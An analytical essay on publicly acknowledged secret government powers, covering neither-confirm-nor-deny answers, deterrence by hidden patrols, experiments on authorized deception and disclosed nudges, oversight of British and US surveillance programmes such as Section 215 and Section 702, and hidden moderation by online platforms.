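Refusing to confirm or deny sounds evasive, but sometimes no other answer will protect the secret. Suppose that in the city where officials may open letters, a thousand residents write in to ask whether anyone has read their post. Officials have read the letters of forty of them. If they answer "no" to the other 960 and "that's classified" to the forty, a poisoner can find out whether they have read his letters just by asking. Refusing to confirm or deny in those forty cases alone would reveal just as much. Even if officials refused the forty and half of the others,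 a refusal would raise the chance that they had read your letters from 4% to nearly 8%. An answer gives nothing away only if officials are just as likely to give it to people whose letters they haven't read as to people whose letters they have.

Officials have to refuse everyone who asks whether their letters have been opened, including people whose letters nobody has touched and who would be relieved to hear it. Unfortunately, this also protects an official who opened a letter without asking a judge.

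Governments must therefore often disclose the category of secret instead of the individual item. The city can publish its rule for opening letters and the number opened each year, while refusing to answer questions about any particular person until it is time to notify the writer. Pozen also wants judges to limit claims of secrecy to specific content as far as possible. He criticizes the Bush administration for trying to use the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a court, to cover whole categories of activity.

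Admitting only to a general category of secret works only if the category is large enough. A poisoner learns little from hearing that officials read forty people's letters if hundreds of people in the city might interest those officials. But if there are only three plotters and the city announces that it is reading the letters of three plotters, they will stop writing. Sagar's objection succeeds for secrets like these. The Manhattan Project was a similar case because it was almost alone in its category. If the government had admitted in 1943 that it was building an entirely new kind of bomb, German physicists could have made a good guess at the rest. Admitting only to "military research" would have been safer but would have told citizens almost nothing.

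Admitting that a secret exists may defeat its purpose less often than officials suggest. Chinen points out that intelligence sources and methods don't all need the same protection, because some are already generally known and some are harder to evade than others. Criminals have known for decades that the police can tap telephones, but many still use phones because it is hard to run a conspiracy without communicating. Chinen adds that a source is only as valuable as the intelligence it provides, which may have little influence on policy. When officials say that admitting to a method would ruin it, an overseer can reasonably ask whether their targets already assume it is being used and what they could do to evade it.

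### Hidden checks that people know about

For some secret powers the announcement is useful in itself. A hidden police patrol can deter only drivers who think it may be there.

Suppose a driver is deciding whether to use her phone at the wheel. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that the police will catch her, *s* the penalty and *g* her gain from the offence. If she cares only about the expected result, she will leave the phone alone when *p* × *s* is greater than *g*. The police have 6 patrols for 50 similar roads, *s* is 1,000 and *g* is 100. For simplicity, assume that a patrol catches every offender on its road and that drivers believe what the police announce.

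| What the police announce | Chance of being caught, as drivers see it | Expected penalty | Roads on which drivers are deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six patrols somewhere on the 50 roads | 12% | 120 | 50 |
| Six patrols somewhere on 10 named roads | 60% on those 10, 0 elsewhere | 600 or 0 | 10 |
| The exact places | 100% on 6 roads, 0 elsewhere | 1,000 or 0 | 6 |

Second-order publicity can make a secret more effective, as it does with police patrols. If the police announce that they have six patrols but hide the locations, they deter drivers on every road. If they publish the locations, they deter drivers on only six roads. If they keep the whole scheme secret, they deter nobody until word gets round.

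In this example, hidden patrols deter drivers only if the chance of being caught exceeds *g*/*s*, which is 10%, so the police need more than five patrols. With four, the expected penalty falls to 80 and hidden patrols deter nobody, whereas publishing their locations would still protect four roads. The change is this abrupt only because every driver in the example gains exactly 100. If gains were spread evenly between 0 and 200, four hidden patrols would deter 40% of drivers across all 50 roads, equivalent to clearing 20 roads, and six would deter 60%, equivalent to clearing 30.

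The model also gives the police a reason to lie. A force with four patrols could claim to have six, and as long as drivers believed it, the lie would work as well as the truth. But citizens would then be wrong about the power they had authorized, which is another reason to review the details afterwards.

The argument doesn't extend to every hidden check. Police trying to identify who runs a smuggling ring need the smugglers to keep using the same road, and announcing that there are hidden checks on it may drive them to another. Declaring a secret power helps most when officials want to prevent an offence and don't need to catch anyone.

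### Agreeing to be misled

The patrols work only if the secret is kept after the announcement. Researchers have tested something similar in studies of the placebo effect, the improvement people may feel after a treatment with no active ingredient. The effect depends partly on what people expect, so a researcher may want to tell volunteers that a plain moisturizer is an anaesthetic. Researchers usually explain the deception when the study is over.

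Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, object that volunteers who learn of a deception only after a study have lost the chance to refuse. They propose "authorized deception", in which volunteers read before joining that the researchers have intentionally misdescribed parts of the study and will explain them at the end, and that an independent ethics committee has found the description of the main risks accurate. Their proposal is very close to what Gutmann and Thompson ask of governments.

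People who are told they might be deceived may become suspicious, and the deception may stop working. Miller and colleagues describe two earlier tests of this. In 1974, Holmes and Bennett falsely told psychology students that they would receive painful electric shocks. Some students had heard beforehand that psychologists occasionally deceive people, but their anxiety, pulse and breathing were no different from the others'. In 1986, Wiener and Erker gave 68 students transcripts from a rape trial and misinformed some of them about the verdict. Warning students that this might happen did not change how they assigned responsibility. Miller and colleagues treat both results cautiously, because psychology students may expect to be deceived even without a warning.

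Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tested the full proposal on 40 adults, mostly students. They put a moisturizer on two patches of each person's forearm and said that the cream on one patch was a new anaesthetic called Alevocaine. Then they applied painful heat to both patches, secretly turning it down under the "anaesthetic" so that the cream seemed to work. In the final test, they applied the same heat to both. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 20 people who had received no warning rated the pain 1.40 points lower under the fake anaesthetic. The 20 who had agreed to be misled rated it 1.05 points lower.

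The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.57), and Martin and Katz concluded that the warning does not affect the size of the placebo effect. A sample of 40 people is too small to establish that. The standard deviations they report imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from roughly 0.9 points in favour of the warned group to 1.6 points against it. The placebo clearly worked on people who had agreed to be misled, but the warning could still have weakened it considerably.

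Nobody refused to take part after reading the warning, and nobody withdrew their data afterwards. Most of the warned group wondered what the researchers had misdescribed, but only nine suspected that Alevocaine might not be a real drug, compared with seven in the unwarned group. When asked later, 13 of the 20 warned participants clearly preferred having been warned, while 17 of the 20 unwarned participants said they would not have preferred to know. People may have approved of whatever had happened to them, so approval after the fact is rather weak evidence of consent.

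*A randomized, controlled, equivalence study of authorized versus non-authorized deception* (Gogtay, Kuyare and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger trial in Mumbai, on dental patients with real pain. After each patient had a molar removed, the researchers gave them all the same painkiller, but labelled it "expensive" for some and "inexpensive" for others. They had warned 112 of the patients that they would be deceived in some way, but not the other 105. Median pain scores were similar, at 2 with the warning and 3 without it.

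Although the warning left the main result intact, it may have changed how patients behaved. Among the warned patients, 30% of those given the "inexpensive" drug took extra medication, compared with 12.5% of those given the "expensive" one. Among the unwarned patients, the label made little difference. Perhaps people who know that something is false look harder at everything else, including the label. The result may also be due to chance, since this was one of several comparisons, and a rough test of whether the label mattered more to the warned patients falls just short of statistical significance.

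Some online volunteers now give this kind of consent to a whole category of studies. The research platform Prolific invites people to studies that use deception only if they have already said they are comfortable with them, according to its *What are deception studies*. These volunteers may later take part in a study supposedly about marketing that is really about discrimination. When they agreed, they didn't know which study it would be or what the lie was.

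Before asking people to authorize a secret, researchers should also check that they need it. ACRP's *Open-Label (Honest) Placebos May Work as Well as Double-Blind Placebos* (2021) describes a trial in which some patients with irritable bowel syndrome knowingly took an inert pill. Their symptoms improved as much as those of patients who took a placebo double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting what. Concealment seems to have added nothing in this case, though many people had thought it essential to the placebo effect.

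### Telling people about a default

A larger body of research is about "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding anything or changing prices. The most common example is a default, the option that takes effect if you do nothing, such as a pre-ticked box. The philosopher Luc Bovens thought nudges typically "work best in the dark".

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this by asking 758 people to fill in a hypothetical form about their medical care at the end of life. The form covered five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. On some forms the boxes for prolonging life were already ticked, while others favoured comfort by default. Among people who learned about the defaults only afterwards, 46.9% chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2% when it wasn't, a gap of 17 percentage points. Among people told beforehand, the figures were 50.7%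 and 41.2%, a gap of about 10 points. The default still had an effect after the warning, but the gap was about two-fifths smaller.

Nothing was hidden from these people, because the warning described both versions of the form and they could see which boxes were ticked. With a declared secret power, people know that the power exists but not when officials are using it. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, mentions a closer parallel, in which a government records publicly that it uses nudges but leaves it open whether people can spot a particular one. Nearly all the experiments he reviews put a message beside the choice instead. If a default still influences people despite such an explicit message, it would probably do so despite a general notice too, although a vague notice might make people suspicious of choices that nobody had nudged.

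Later experiments have mostly found that disclosure makes little difference. In 2018, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues published a laboratory experiment with real money, in which a default amount increased people's contributions to reducing carbon emissions. Telling people that the default might influence them, telling them its purpose, or doing both did not significantly change its effect. Michaelsen's review includes an exception, an experiment by Gråd and colleagues in which disclosure cut the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%.

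Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. On average, disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). But the difference disappeared when they used only studies that also had a group without any nudge. Their corrections for unpublished results also gave different estimates, two near zero and a third of 0.40. The data provide little evidence that disclosure usually ruins a nudge, and not much more that it helps.

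One explanation for the small effects is that many participants didn't take in the disclosure. Michaelsen notes that in several studies only about half or fewer could correctly answer simple multiple-choice questions about it. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of participants noticed without help that someone had preselected an option, and a message pointing this out raised the share only to almost 60%. Governments have the same problem with public notices, and announcing a secret power doesn't make it public in any useful sense if half the public misunderstands the announcement.

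People may also be happy to follow a default they have noticed. De Ridder and colleagues (2022), in *Nudgeability*, suggest that people may treat a default as a recommendation, and cite experiments in which a preselected list of university courses worked better when students knew that the university had chosen it. Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, found no harm from disclosure on average, and their 2023 working paper, with 623 participants, reported that people who decided slowly were more likely to keep a default if they knew about it. These findings are encouraging for pension schemes but less relevant to hidden patrols, because smugglers won't treat a police announcement as a recommendation.

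### How far the experiments reach

In all these experiments, the people being misled or nudged had little reason to resist. A volunteer gains little by working out that Alevocaine is a moisturizer, but a smuggler who works out where the patrol is can keep his cargo. The experiments are evidence about the citizens who live under a declared secret power, most of whom don't want to defeat it. The deterrence model is a better guide to the people the power targets, but it assumes that they weigh risks against gains and believe what officials tell them.

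The stakes were also low and the secrets short-lived. Of the 117 results that Bruns, Fillon and colleagues combined, 103 came from studies of defaults and only two from outside the laboratory or the internet. Those two concerned food choices, and disclosure made almost no difference in either. The dental patients were in real pain, but they received standard treatment whatever the label said and learned the truth the next day. Each had also personally agreed and could have refused, unlike a citizen who is outvoted on a secret power.

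The timing of disclosure seems to affect trust. In some of the studies that Michaelsen reviews, people thought worse of whoever had set a default when they learned about it only after choosing. Other studies found no such loss of trust when people were told before they chose.

A single experiment can't show the effects of repeated deception. In a review of psychological research, Hertwig (2002) and a co-author found that having been deceived makes people suspicious. Experimental economists generally forbid deception partly for this reason. *What is considered deception in experimental economics* explains that participants who distrust one researcher may also distrust the next, even an honest one. Similarly, if a police force announced that it would sometimes lie to the public, fewer people might believe its appeals for witnesses. The risk would be smaller if it only refused to say where its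 patrols were.

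## How acknowledged secret powers have been checked in practice

After a government announces a secret power, someone still has to check whether officials stay within its limits. Sagar doubts that democratic institutions can do this reliably. He argues that public criteria, overseers and later disclosure all depend on the cooperation of the officials they are supposed to restrain, and that democracies therefore rely on leaks.

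### Why Sagar thinks democracies rely on leaks

Gutmann and Thompson's criterion relies on the executive to judge how much explanation is safe. Citizens could instead ask legislators and judges to inspect the secrets for them. But the executive runs the intelligence agencies and can limit what these overseers see. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee, including the Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden, learned from the press that President George W. Bush had authorized wiretapping without warrants.

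Judges can often review the government's secrecy decisions but are reluctant to overrule them. When someone requests a classified document under the Freedom of Information Act, American courts may decide afresh whether the government must release it. Sagar cites a review of hundreds of such cases that found courts nearly always sided with the government. In a 1985 case, the Supreme Court explained that the director of central intelligence, unlike judges, is familiar with "the whole picture."

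Better rules on access, or special courts, might solve these problems. Sagar's deeper objection is that overseers who work in secret can't raise the alarm. Alexander Hamilton trusted legislators to guard against a conspiracy because at least one of them would surely be honest enough to warn the voters. A member of a secret committee isn't free to do that, so the committee has to decide what to disclose by a rule such as majority vote. A majority from the president's party may protect him, while a majority from the other party may expose decisions that were embarrassing but necessary. Citizens also have no evidence to show them whether the committee is doing its job well.

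Later disclosure is meant to check secret powers by letting everyone see how they were used. Jeremy Bentham argued that the harm done by publicity eventually ends while its benefits continue indefinitely. But officials can destroy the evidence first, as they did in the Iran-Contra affair, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to help Nicaraguan rebels. The executive also decides when disclosure has become harmless. A change of government helps only if the new one wants the facts to come out. Sagar mentions an order by George W. Bush that let a sitting president withhold the papers of earlier ones. Bush issued it shortly before Reagan's papers were due for release, and historians expected those papers to deal with Iran-Contra and with Bush's father.

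Leaks don't depend on the executive's good faith. Sagar points out that the American debates about warrantless wiretapping, secret rendition and interrogation at Guantánamo Bay all began with newspaper reports rather than with a committee or a scheduled release. But he is uneasy about leaks, because a state can't make them legal without authorizing some officials to publish what it has authorized others to classify. Nobody elected the leakers or the reporters, and readers can't check an anonymous source. Judith Miller of the *New York Times* relied on such sources for her reports on Iraqi weapons. Her reports helped make the case for war, but the weapons were never found.

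Officials with concerns could take them to overseers instead of the press, but they may be afraid to. The Senate committee that investigated intelligence on Iraq asked Richard Kerr, a former intelligence official, whether analysts had felt political pressure. When the interviewer said the committee had heard that some had but couldn't find any of them, Kerr replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you."

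Sagar's evidence is unavoidably biased, because outsiders hear about abuses that overseers missed and reporters found, but not about any that a committee quietly stopped. His examples show that oversight sometimes fails badly, but not how often it works.

### Ways to depend less on the secret-keeper

Seats for the opposition on oversight committees make it harder for a president's allies to hide his mistakes. Sagar replies that the opposition has partisan motives too. This is a good objection to letting the opposition control what is released, but a weaker one to giving it a minority of the seats. Minority members don't have the votes to release anything, but they can ask awkward questions, and officials have to anticipate them.

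Heidi Kitrosser described the American constitution as combining public laws with partly secret execution, and she favours disclosure in stages. Congress can require officials to tell a small group of its members about a sensitive programme, and that group can then inform a full committee or the whole of Congress. After the first stage, the executive no longer decides alone whether to tell more people, but the first stage still depends on officials reporting the programme.

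Stirnimann, in *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy*, asks for less. He wants any decision to conceal something to be accountable to at least "another pair of eyes" unaffiliated with the body that made it. Sagar objects to independent regulators in general because they too would apply their own judgment in secret, so citizens would have to assume their impartiality. That is true, but two bodies with different interests would then have to fail instead of one. Pozen's point about the CIA officers and the Justice Department lawyers applies here too, since a reviewer is more useful if he doesn't share the outlook of the people he reviews.

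Delayed release depends less on the executive if a statute sets the date. Officials who want to keep a file closed must then ask for an extension, and people will know that they asked. But even Bentham thought defence and foreign relations hardly allowed any fixed limit.

The people a secret power affects might also check it themselves. Santoro and Kumar (2024), in *Liberty, Secrecy, and the Right of Assessment*, start from the idea that someone who has a right is entitled to know, as far as possible, what might prevent her from enjoying it. Governments sometimes can't tell her at the time, so Santoro and Kumar propose that secret interference is legitimate only if she can assess the circumstances afterwards, and that the government then owes her a justification. Unlike a committee seat, this right of assessment would belong to everyone whose rights officials had secretly interfered with.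 It would be of little use to people who never learned of the interference, so in practice the government would have to notify them, as officials in the city that opens letters do within a year.

### British surveillance before and after avowal

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked many documents about American and British surveillance. Several rights groups then took the British government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about the intelligence agencies and can examine secret evidence in closed hearings. Its judgments come close to an experiment on second-order publicity, because the Tribunal judged the same powers before and after the public knew about them.

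The law it applied comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", and people must be able to find that law and foresee roughly how it will affect them. In *Weber and Saravia v Germany* (2006), the court explained that this does not rule out secret surveillance. People need not be able to foresee when the authorities are likely to intercept their communications and so change their behaviour, but the law must give them an adequate indication of when and on what conditions officials may use such measures. The court expected a statute to specify, among other things, who could be a target, how long surveillance could last and when officials had to destroy the recordings. This is very close to the rule for opening letters, which poisoners could read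 without learning whether anyone was opening their own letters.

Snowden's documents described two American programmes, Prism, which collects data from internet companies, and Upstream, which collects data as it travels across the internet. The rights groups asked whether British agencies could lawfully obtain Britons' communications from these programmes. After two closed hearings in the case, the government disclosed a summary of its internal rules. The agencies could ask the Americans for raw intercepted communications only if a minister had already issued a British warrant covering them. In exceptional cases they could ask without such a warrant, but the minister had to decide on the request personally. The agencies had never made an exceptional request. They also had to protect whatever they received as if they had intercepted it themselves.

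In *Liberty v Government Communications Headquarters* (2014), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found these arrangements lawful, apart from a possible gap in the safeguards for exceptional requests. It left open whether they had been lawful before anyone outside the government could read about them. In *Liberty v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2015), the tribunal ruled that the regime had breached the Convention until the disclosures, "but now complies". The judges were satisfied that adequate controls on officials existed, but found a breach because the public had not known about them.

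The government argued that the public already knew that some arrangements existed. The claimants replied that the public didn't know what they contained, and the Tribunal agreed. A parliamentary committee had said in July 2013 that British warrants were in place, but a reader couldn't have told whether they were required or just happened to be in place. So the Tribunal refused to accept an admission that rules exist as a substitute for some account of their content.

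According to Bernal, in *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others*, this was the first complaint the Tribunal had upheld against the intelligence services in its fifteen years. Simonsen (2015), in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the rule of law*, nevertheless called it a "hollow victory". The government lost on its past conduct, but it had already won on its future conduct by publishing a page or so of rules, and no official had to stop doing anything. The claimants did gain something they could use later, because anyone who learned the facts could now recognise a breach of the published rules.

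The claimants still had difficulty learning the facts. In a follow-up ruling, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal considered whether the agencies had treated each claimant unlawfully, and made no determination in Liberty's favour. That could mean that nobody had intercepted Liberty's messages or that somebody had done so lawfully, and Liberty couldn't find out which. Amnesty International learned that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had kept Amnesty's emails for longer than the agency's internal rules allowed. The Tribunal first attributed these emails to an Egyptian rights group and corrected the mistake some days later. Nobody outside GCHQ would have known about the breach without a body that could read the secret files.

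### Bulk data and the date of avowal

The second British case concerned two kinds of data, mostly about people the agencies had no reason to suspect. "Bulk communications data" records who contacted whom, when, where and how, but not what they said. Telephone and internet companies supplied it under secret directions from ministers. GCHQ first obtained such directions in 1998, and MI5, the domestic security service, in 2005. "Bulk personal datasets" are large collections of records, such as passport, travel and financial records.

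In March 2015 the government admitted holding the datasets, and that November it admitted collecting the communications data. Lawyers in these cases call such an official admission "avowal". In *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that both practices had breached Article 8 until the government avowed them.

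Ministers had taken their power to collect communications data from section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984, which let them give telephone companies directions in the interests of national security. The Tribunal accepted that section 94 covered the practice. The government argued that people could have foreseen the collection, even if nobody had admitted to it, because anyone could have read the section during those thirty-one years. But in a policy paper of October 2010, MI5 had rated its holding of bulk financial data a "HIGH corporate risk" because "there is no public expectation" that it would have such data. Ministers had also not explained the use of section 94 to Parliament despite having several chances, notably during the passage of a major surveillance act in 2000.

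An independent commissioner, usually a retired judge, had inspected the personal datasets twice a year since the end of 2010, and the Tribunal thought this oversight adequate. Responsibility for the communications data was split between two commissioners, and the Tribunal found the oversight inadequate until after July 2015. Yet it found both practices unlawful before avowal, despite four years of competent inspection of the datasets. Stirnimann's second pair of eyes is therefore not enough to satisfy Article 8, at least as the Tribunal understood it, if the public doesn't know the practice exists.

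After avowal, the Tribunal found that both practices complied, though it postponed two questions: proportionality and the transfer of data to third parties, according to a later judgment by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Much of the practice stayed the same. A minister's direction to a telephone company still had no time limit. The agencies still didn't need a judge's approval or have to tell people afterwards that they had looked at their data. The Tribunal acknowledged that the rules could be better, but held that this did not make them unlawful.

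Some things did change, mostly because more people were now looking. By December 2015 the commissioner had more staff, and his inspectors could search MI5's records of who had accessed the data and why. He criticized MI5 for letting officials who were not independent enough approve access. MI5 rejected the criticism but agreed to a new procedure on 7 July 2016, less than three weeks before the hearing. In November 2016 Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act, which set out bulk powers explicitly and required judges to approve the warrants.

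The European Court of Human Rights later required more than the Tribunal had, so publicity about a power was still necessary to make it lawful but no longer nearly sufficient. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), its Grand Chamber considered the British system for intercepting communications in bulk, which the Tribunal had found lawful in December 2014. The court repeated the *Weber* rule that people need not be able to foresee when they will be under surveillance. But it found a breach of Article 8 because the warrants had been approved by ministers, not an independent body, the ministers hadn't seen what categories of search terms the agencies would use, and nobody had to give prior approval for search terms linked to particular people. It required independent checks from the first authorization to the final review. It found no breach in the published rules for receiving intelligence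 from other countries.

### A public statute with a secret meaning

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the FBI ask a court for "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. A reader would probably have thought of a suspect's hotel bill or library record. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance applications in secret, accepted a much wider reading. It allowed the NSA to collect the records of nearly all calls made through major telephone companies, reasoning that all of them were relevant because the agency might need to search them later. Although the statute was public, the court's interpretation of it was a deep secret.

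The secret court did catch officials breaking its rules. Analysts were supposed to search the records only for numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. In early 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been automatically checking new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the protections had been violated so often that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively". He restricted the NSA's access for some months. The public could not read his order until September 2013, and in the meantime Congress renewed Section 215 twice.

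Wyden knew about the programme from the intelligence committee. In May 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted the act, but he wasn't allowed to reveal the interpretation. At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. AEI's *Secrecy in Tension with Democracy and Privacy* (2025), an opinion piece from an American think tank, quotes the reply, "No, sir," and calls it a usurpation of power that the people had delegated to Congress. The complaint is strongly worded but sound. Clapper could have declined to answer in public. Instead, his false answer gave people a reason to stop asking, as the Chicago police's denial about the Stingray had done.

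The press published the first of Snowden's documents, an order for telephone records, less than three months later. The government then began to release figures. The NSA had approved 423 telephone numbers or similar identifiers in 2013, and 161 in 2014, for searching a collection that covered most of the country. An independent oversight board reported in January 2014 that it could find no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 did not authorize the programme.

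Congress ended the bulk collection with the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, which limited the NSA to requesting records connected with particular search terms from the companies. The act also required the government to publish the secret court's significant interpretations of law, at least in summary. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records collected under the narrower programme after discovering that it had received some it had no authority to hold. This time the public learned about the problem from the NSA, within months. The power lapsed in March 2020.

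### A public statute with secret targets

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the closest real example of a large-scale declared secret power. Congress enacted it in 2008, after the *New York Times* exposed the Bush administration's wiretapping. It allowed intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target.

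The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains how the checks work. Each year the attorney general and the director certify which categories of intelligence the agencies will collect. By 2025 the categories were foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and drug trafficking. The two officials also submit rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what the agencies have collected. The secret court, which has eleven judges, can approve the certifications and rules for up to a year. Analysts choose the targets and must write down their reasons. The Justice Department reviews every choice the NSA makes, and officials must report each breach they identify to the court and to Congress.

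In September 2025, the government released the rules that the court had approved that March. The public can learn the categories, the conditions and roughly how many targets there are, but not who they are. HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities* gives an estimate of 129,080 targets for 2017. By 2025 there were 349,823, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Citizens can see from these figures that a power they were told about in 2008 has become much larger, but not whether the growth was justified.

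The main dispute concerns Americans' communications. When a foreign target writes to someone in Chicago, the agencies collect the message, and the FBI can later search the database for that person's name without a warrant. In May 2023 the government released a court opinion that described many improper searches. FBI staff had searched for people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and for some 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Officials outside the FBI had found these breaches by auditing its records, without help from a leaker.

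Congress responded to this record when it renewed the power for two years in April 2024. The law required FBI staff to write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American, and it required the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days. The number of searches had already fallen from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023. It dropped to 5,518 in 2024, according to Newsday (2025), then rose to 7,413 in 2025. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) counts 56 changes in the 2024 law and reports that supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the figures. A lower count is consistent with better behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the remaining searches were justified, and it leaves out any search that the FBI didn't recognize or record as one.

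Judges also disagree about whether such searches need a warrant. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* reports that a federal court in New York found in December 2024 that they need a warrant or a recognized exception, while the secret court has rejected that argument. This disagreement is at least public, whereas under Section 215 only one side had been able to argue.

Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, when its 2024 renewal expired after a short extension, but collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals remain valid until they expire, and that the secret court reportedly granted a one-year approval in March 2026. The agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, they will generally need a separate court order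 for each target, based on evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

Supporters in both parties want to restore the power before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the power. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement and says he has never felt so close to real reform. As of early December 2026, Congress had not settled the matter.

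### Lessons for the four clauses

The British and American governments differed in how much they had told the public beforehand and in what finally made them say more.

| Secret power | What people could read before avowal | How officials came to avow it |
|---|---|---|
| British access to Prism and Upstream data | That some internal rules existed | In a lawsuit after the Snowden leaks, December 2014 |
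| British bulk personal datasets | General powers to obtain information | To a parliamentary inquiry after the Snowden leaks, March 2015 |
| British bulk communications data | A 1984 statute that did not mention bulk data | With a draft bill, two months after a rights group had challenged the practice in court, November 2015 |
| American bulk telephone records | A 2001 statute without the government's reading of it | After a leak, June 2013 |
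| American collection under Section 702 | Nothing about the wiretapping that preceded it | Partly after a leak in 2005, then by statute in 2008, with more detail after the leaks of 2013 |

None of these avowals was entirely voluntary. Privacy International's *GCHQ-NSA intelligence sharing unlawful, says UK surveillance tribunal* attributes the disclosure of the rules in the first case to the lawsuit. This strongly supports Sagar's account of how deep secrets come to light, but it lends less support to his doubts about overseers, who did better once the public knew what they were overseeing. The British commissioner got his staff and his access to MI5's records after the government had decided to acknowledge the power. Auditors found the FBI's improper searches under a public statute, and Congress tightened the rules within a year of the court opinion's release. Leaks seem to matter most for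 turning deep secrets into shallow ones, after which ordinary institutions can do more to check the powers involved.

Gutmann and Thompson require that the public know the policy. Section 94 and Section 215 were both public, but a citizen who studied them carefully would not have learned that the government was collecting the nation's telephone records. Besides publishing the words that grant a power, officials must therefore publish what they take those words to permit, as Pozen recommended and as the USA FREEDOM Act partly requires.

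The public must also know that officials are withholding details. Clapper's answer shows how easily one official can defeat this requirement, even when a legislator in the room knows the truth. Wyden could not correct him without disclosing the secret. To protect the requirement, a democracy might give overseers a limited right to contradict a false public statement without revealing anything else. Otherwise, officials can rely on the committee's secrecy to keep a lie from being exposed.

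Citizens are supposed to decide in advance whether to allow a secret power. Parliament first voted on explicit bulk powers eighteen years after GCHQ had begun to use them, by which time the agencies could present them as indispensable. Section 702 came closer to this standard, because Congress had to vote on it again every few years. But the court's approval in March 2026 allows collection to continue for nine months after the law's repeal. That approval was still unpublished on 4 December, although two senior senators had asked in April for its release within fifteen days. The grace period avoids a sudden gap in intelligence, but it also means that legislators can let a power lapse without immediately ending its use. In June the chairmen of two Senate committees also asked the secretary of state to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. An expiry date would limit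 very little if a president could restore by order a power that Congress had let expire.

Review after the fact has worked best at revealing totals and breaches of procedure, and worst for the people affected. Anyone can look up how often the FBI searched for Americans in 2025, but an American generally can't find out whether she was one of them. The British Tribunal held in 2016 that the Convention did not oblige the agencies to notify people whose communications they had intercepted. Santoro and Kumar's right of assessment would require much more than this. Notifying hundreds of thousands of foreign targets would ruin much intelligence work, but that doesn't justify failing to tell a campaign donor that an FBI employee improperly searched for their name.

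## Published rules for concealment in online platforms and AI systems

Private companies also publish rules that let them act without telling the people affected. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says on its website that it reduces the spread of "problematic content that does not violate our policies". TikTok keeps some videos out of its main feed and may also make them harder to find in search. Anyone can read these rules, but a user whose video gets few views may not know whether TikTok restricted it or people didn't like it.

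### Posts that quietly lose their audience

The philosopher Étienne Brown calls this practice hidden moderation in *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025). A platform does this when it limits the spread of a post without telling the author, because it considers the post undesirable or thinks it breaks or nearly breaks the platform's rules. The term doesn't cover a post that does badly only because an algorithm predicts that few people will find it interesting. In one version, a platform hides a comment from everyone except its author, who then has little reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

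Brown accepts that the general practice is common knowledge, partly because the platforms announce it, and asks what could still be wrong with it. One answer is the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's argument that people subject to power have a right to an explanation, so that they can follow the rules and contest mistakes. Platforms could provide explanations with little effort, because their moderators can usually see what the company has done to a post. But some philosophers doubt that there is such a right, and Vredenburgh applies it only to institutions that people can't reasonably avoid. Brown thinks large platforms probably qualify, since it is hard to imagine a candidate winning office without them, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

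He argues mainly that citizens have a duty to help make their institutions fair. Platforms distribute attention, and people need attention to influence politics. If a platform hides its penalties, nobody outside can tell whether it treats conservatives, Black Lives Matter supporters or pro-Palestinian activists worse than others. A company that knowingly creates this ignorance and benefits from it therefore wrongs citizens, including those who have never opened an account. Journalists at The Markup looked for evidence that Instagram suppressed pro-Palestinian images of war more often than pro-Israeli ones. They found none, but Meta's staff have the data to settle the question.

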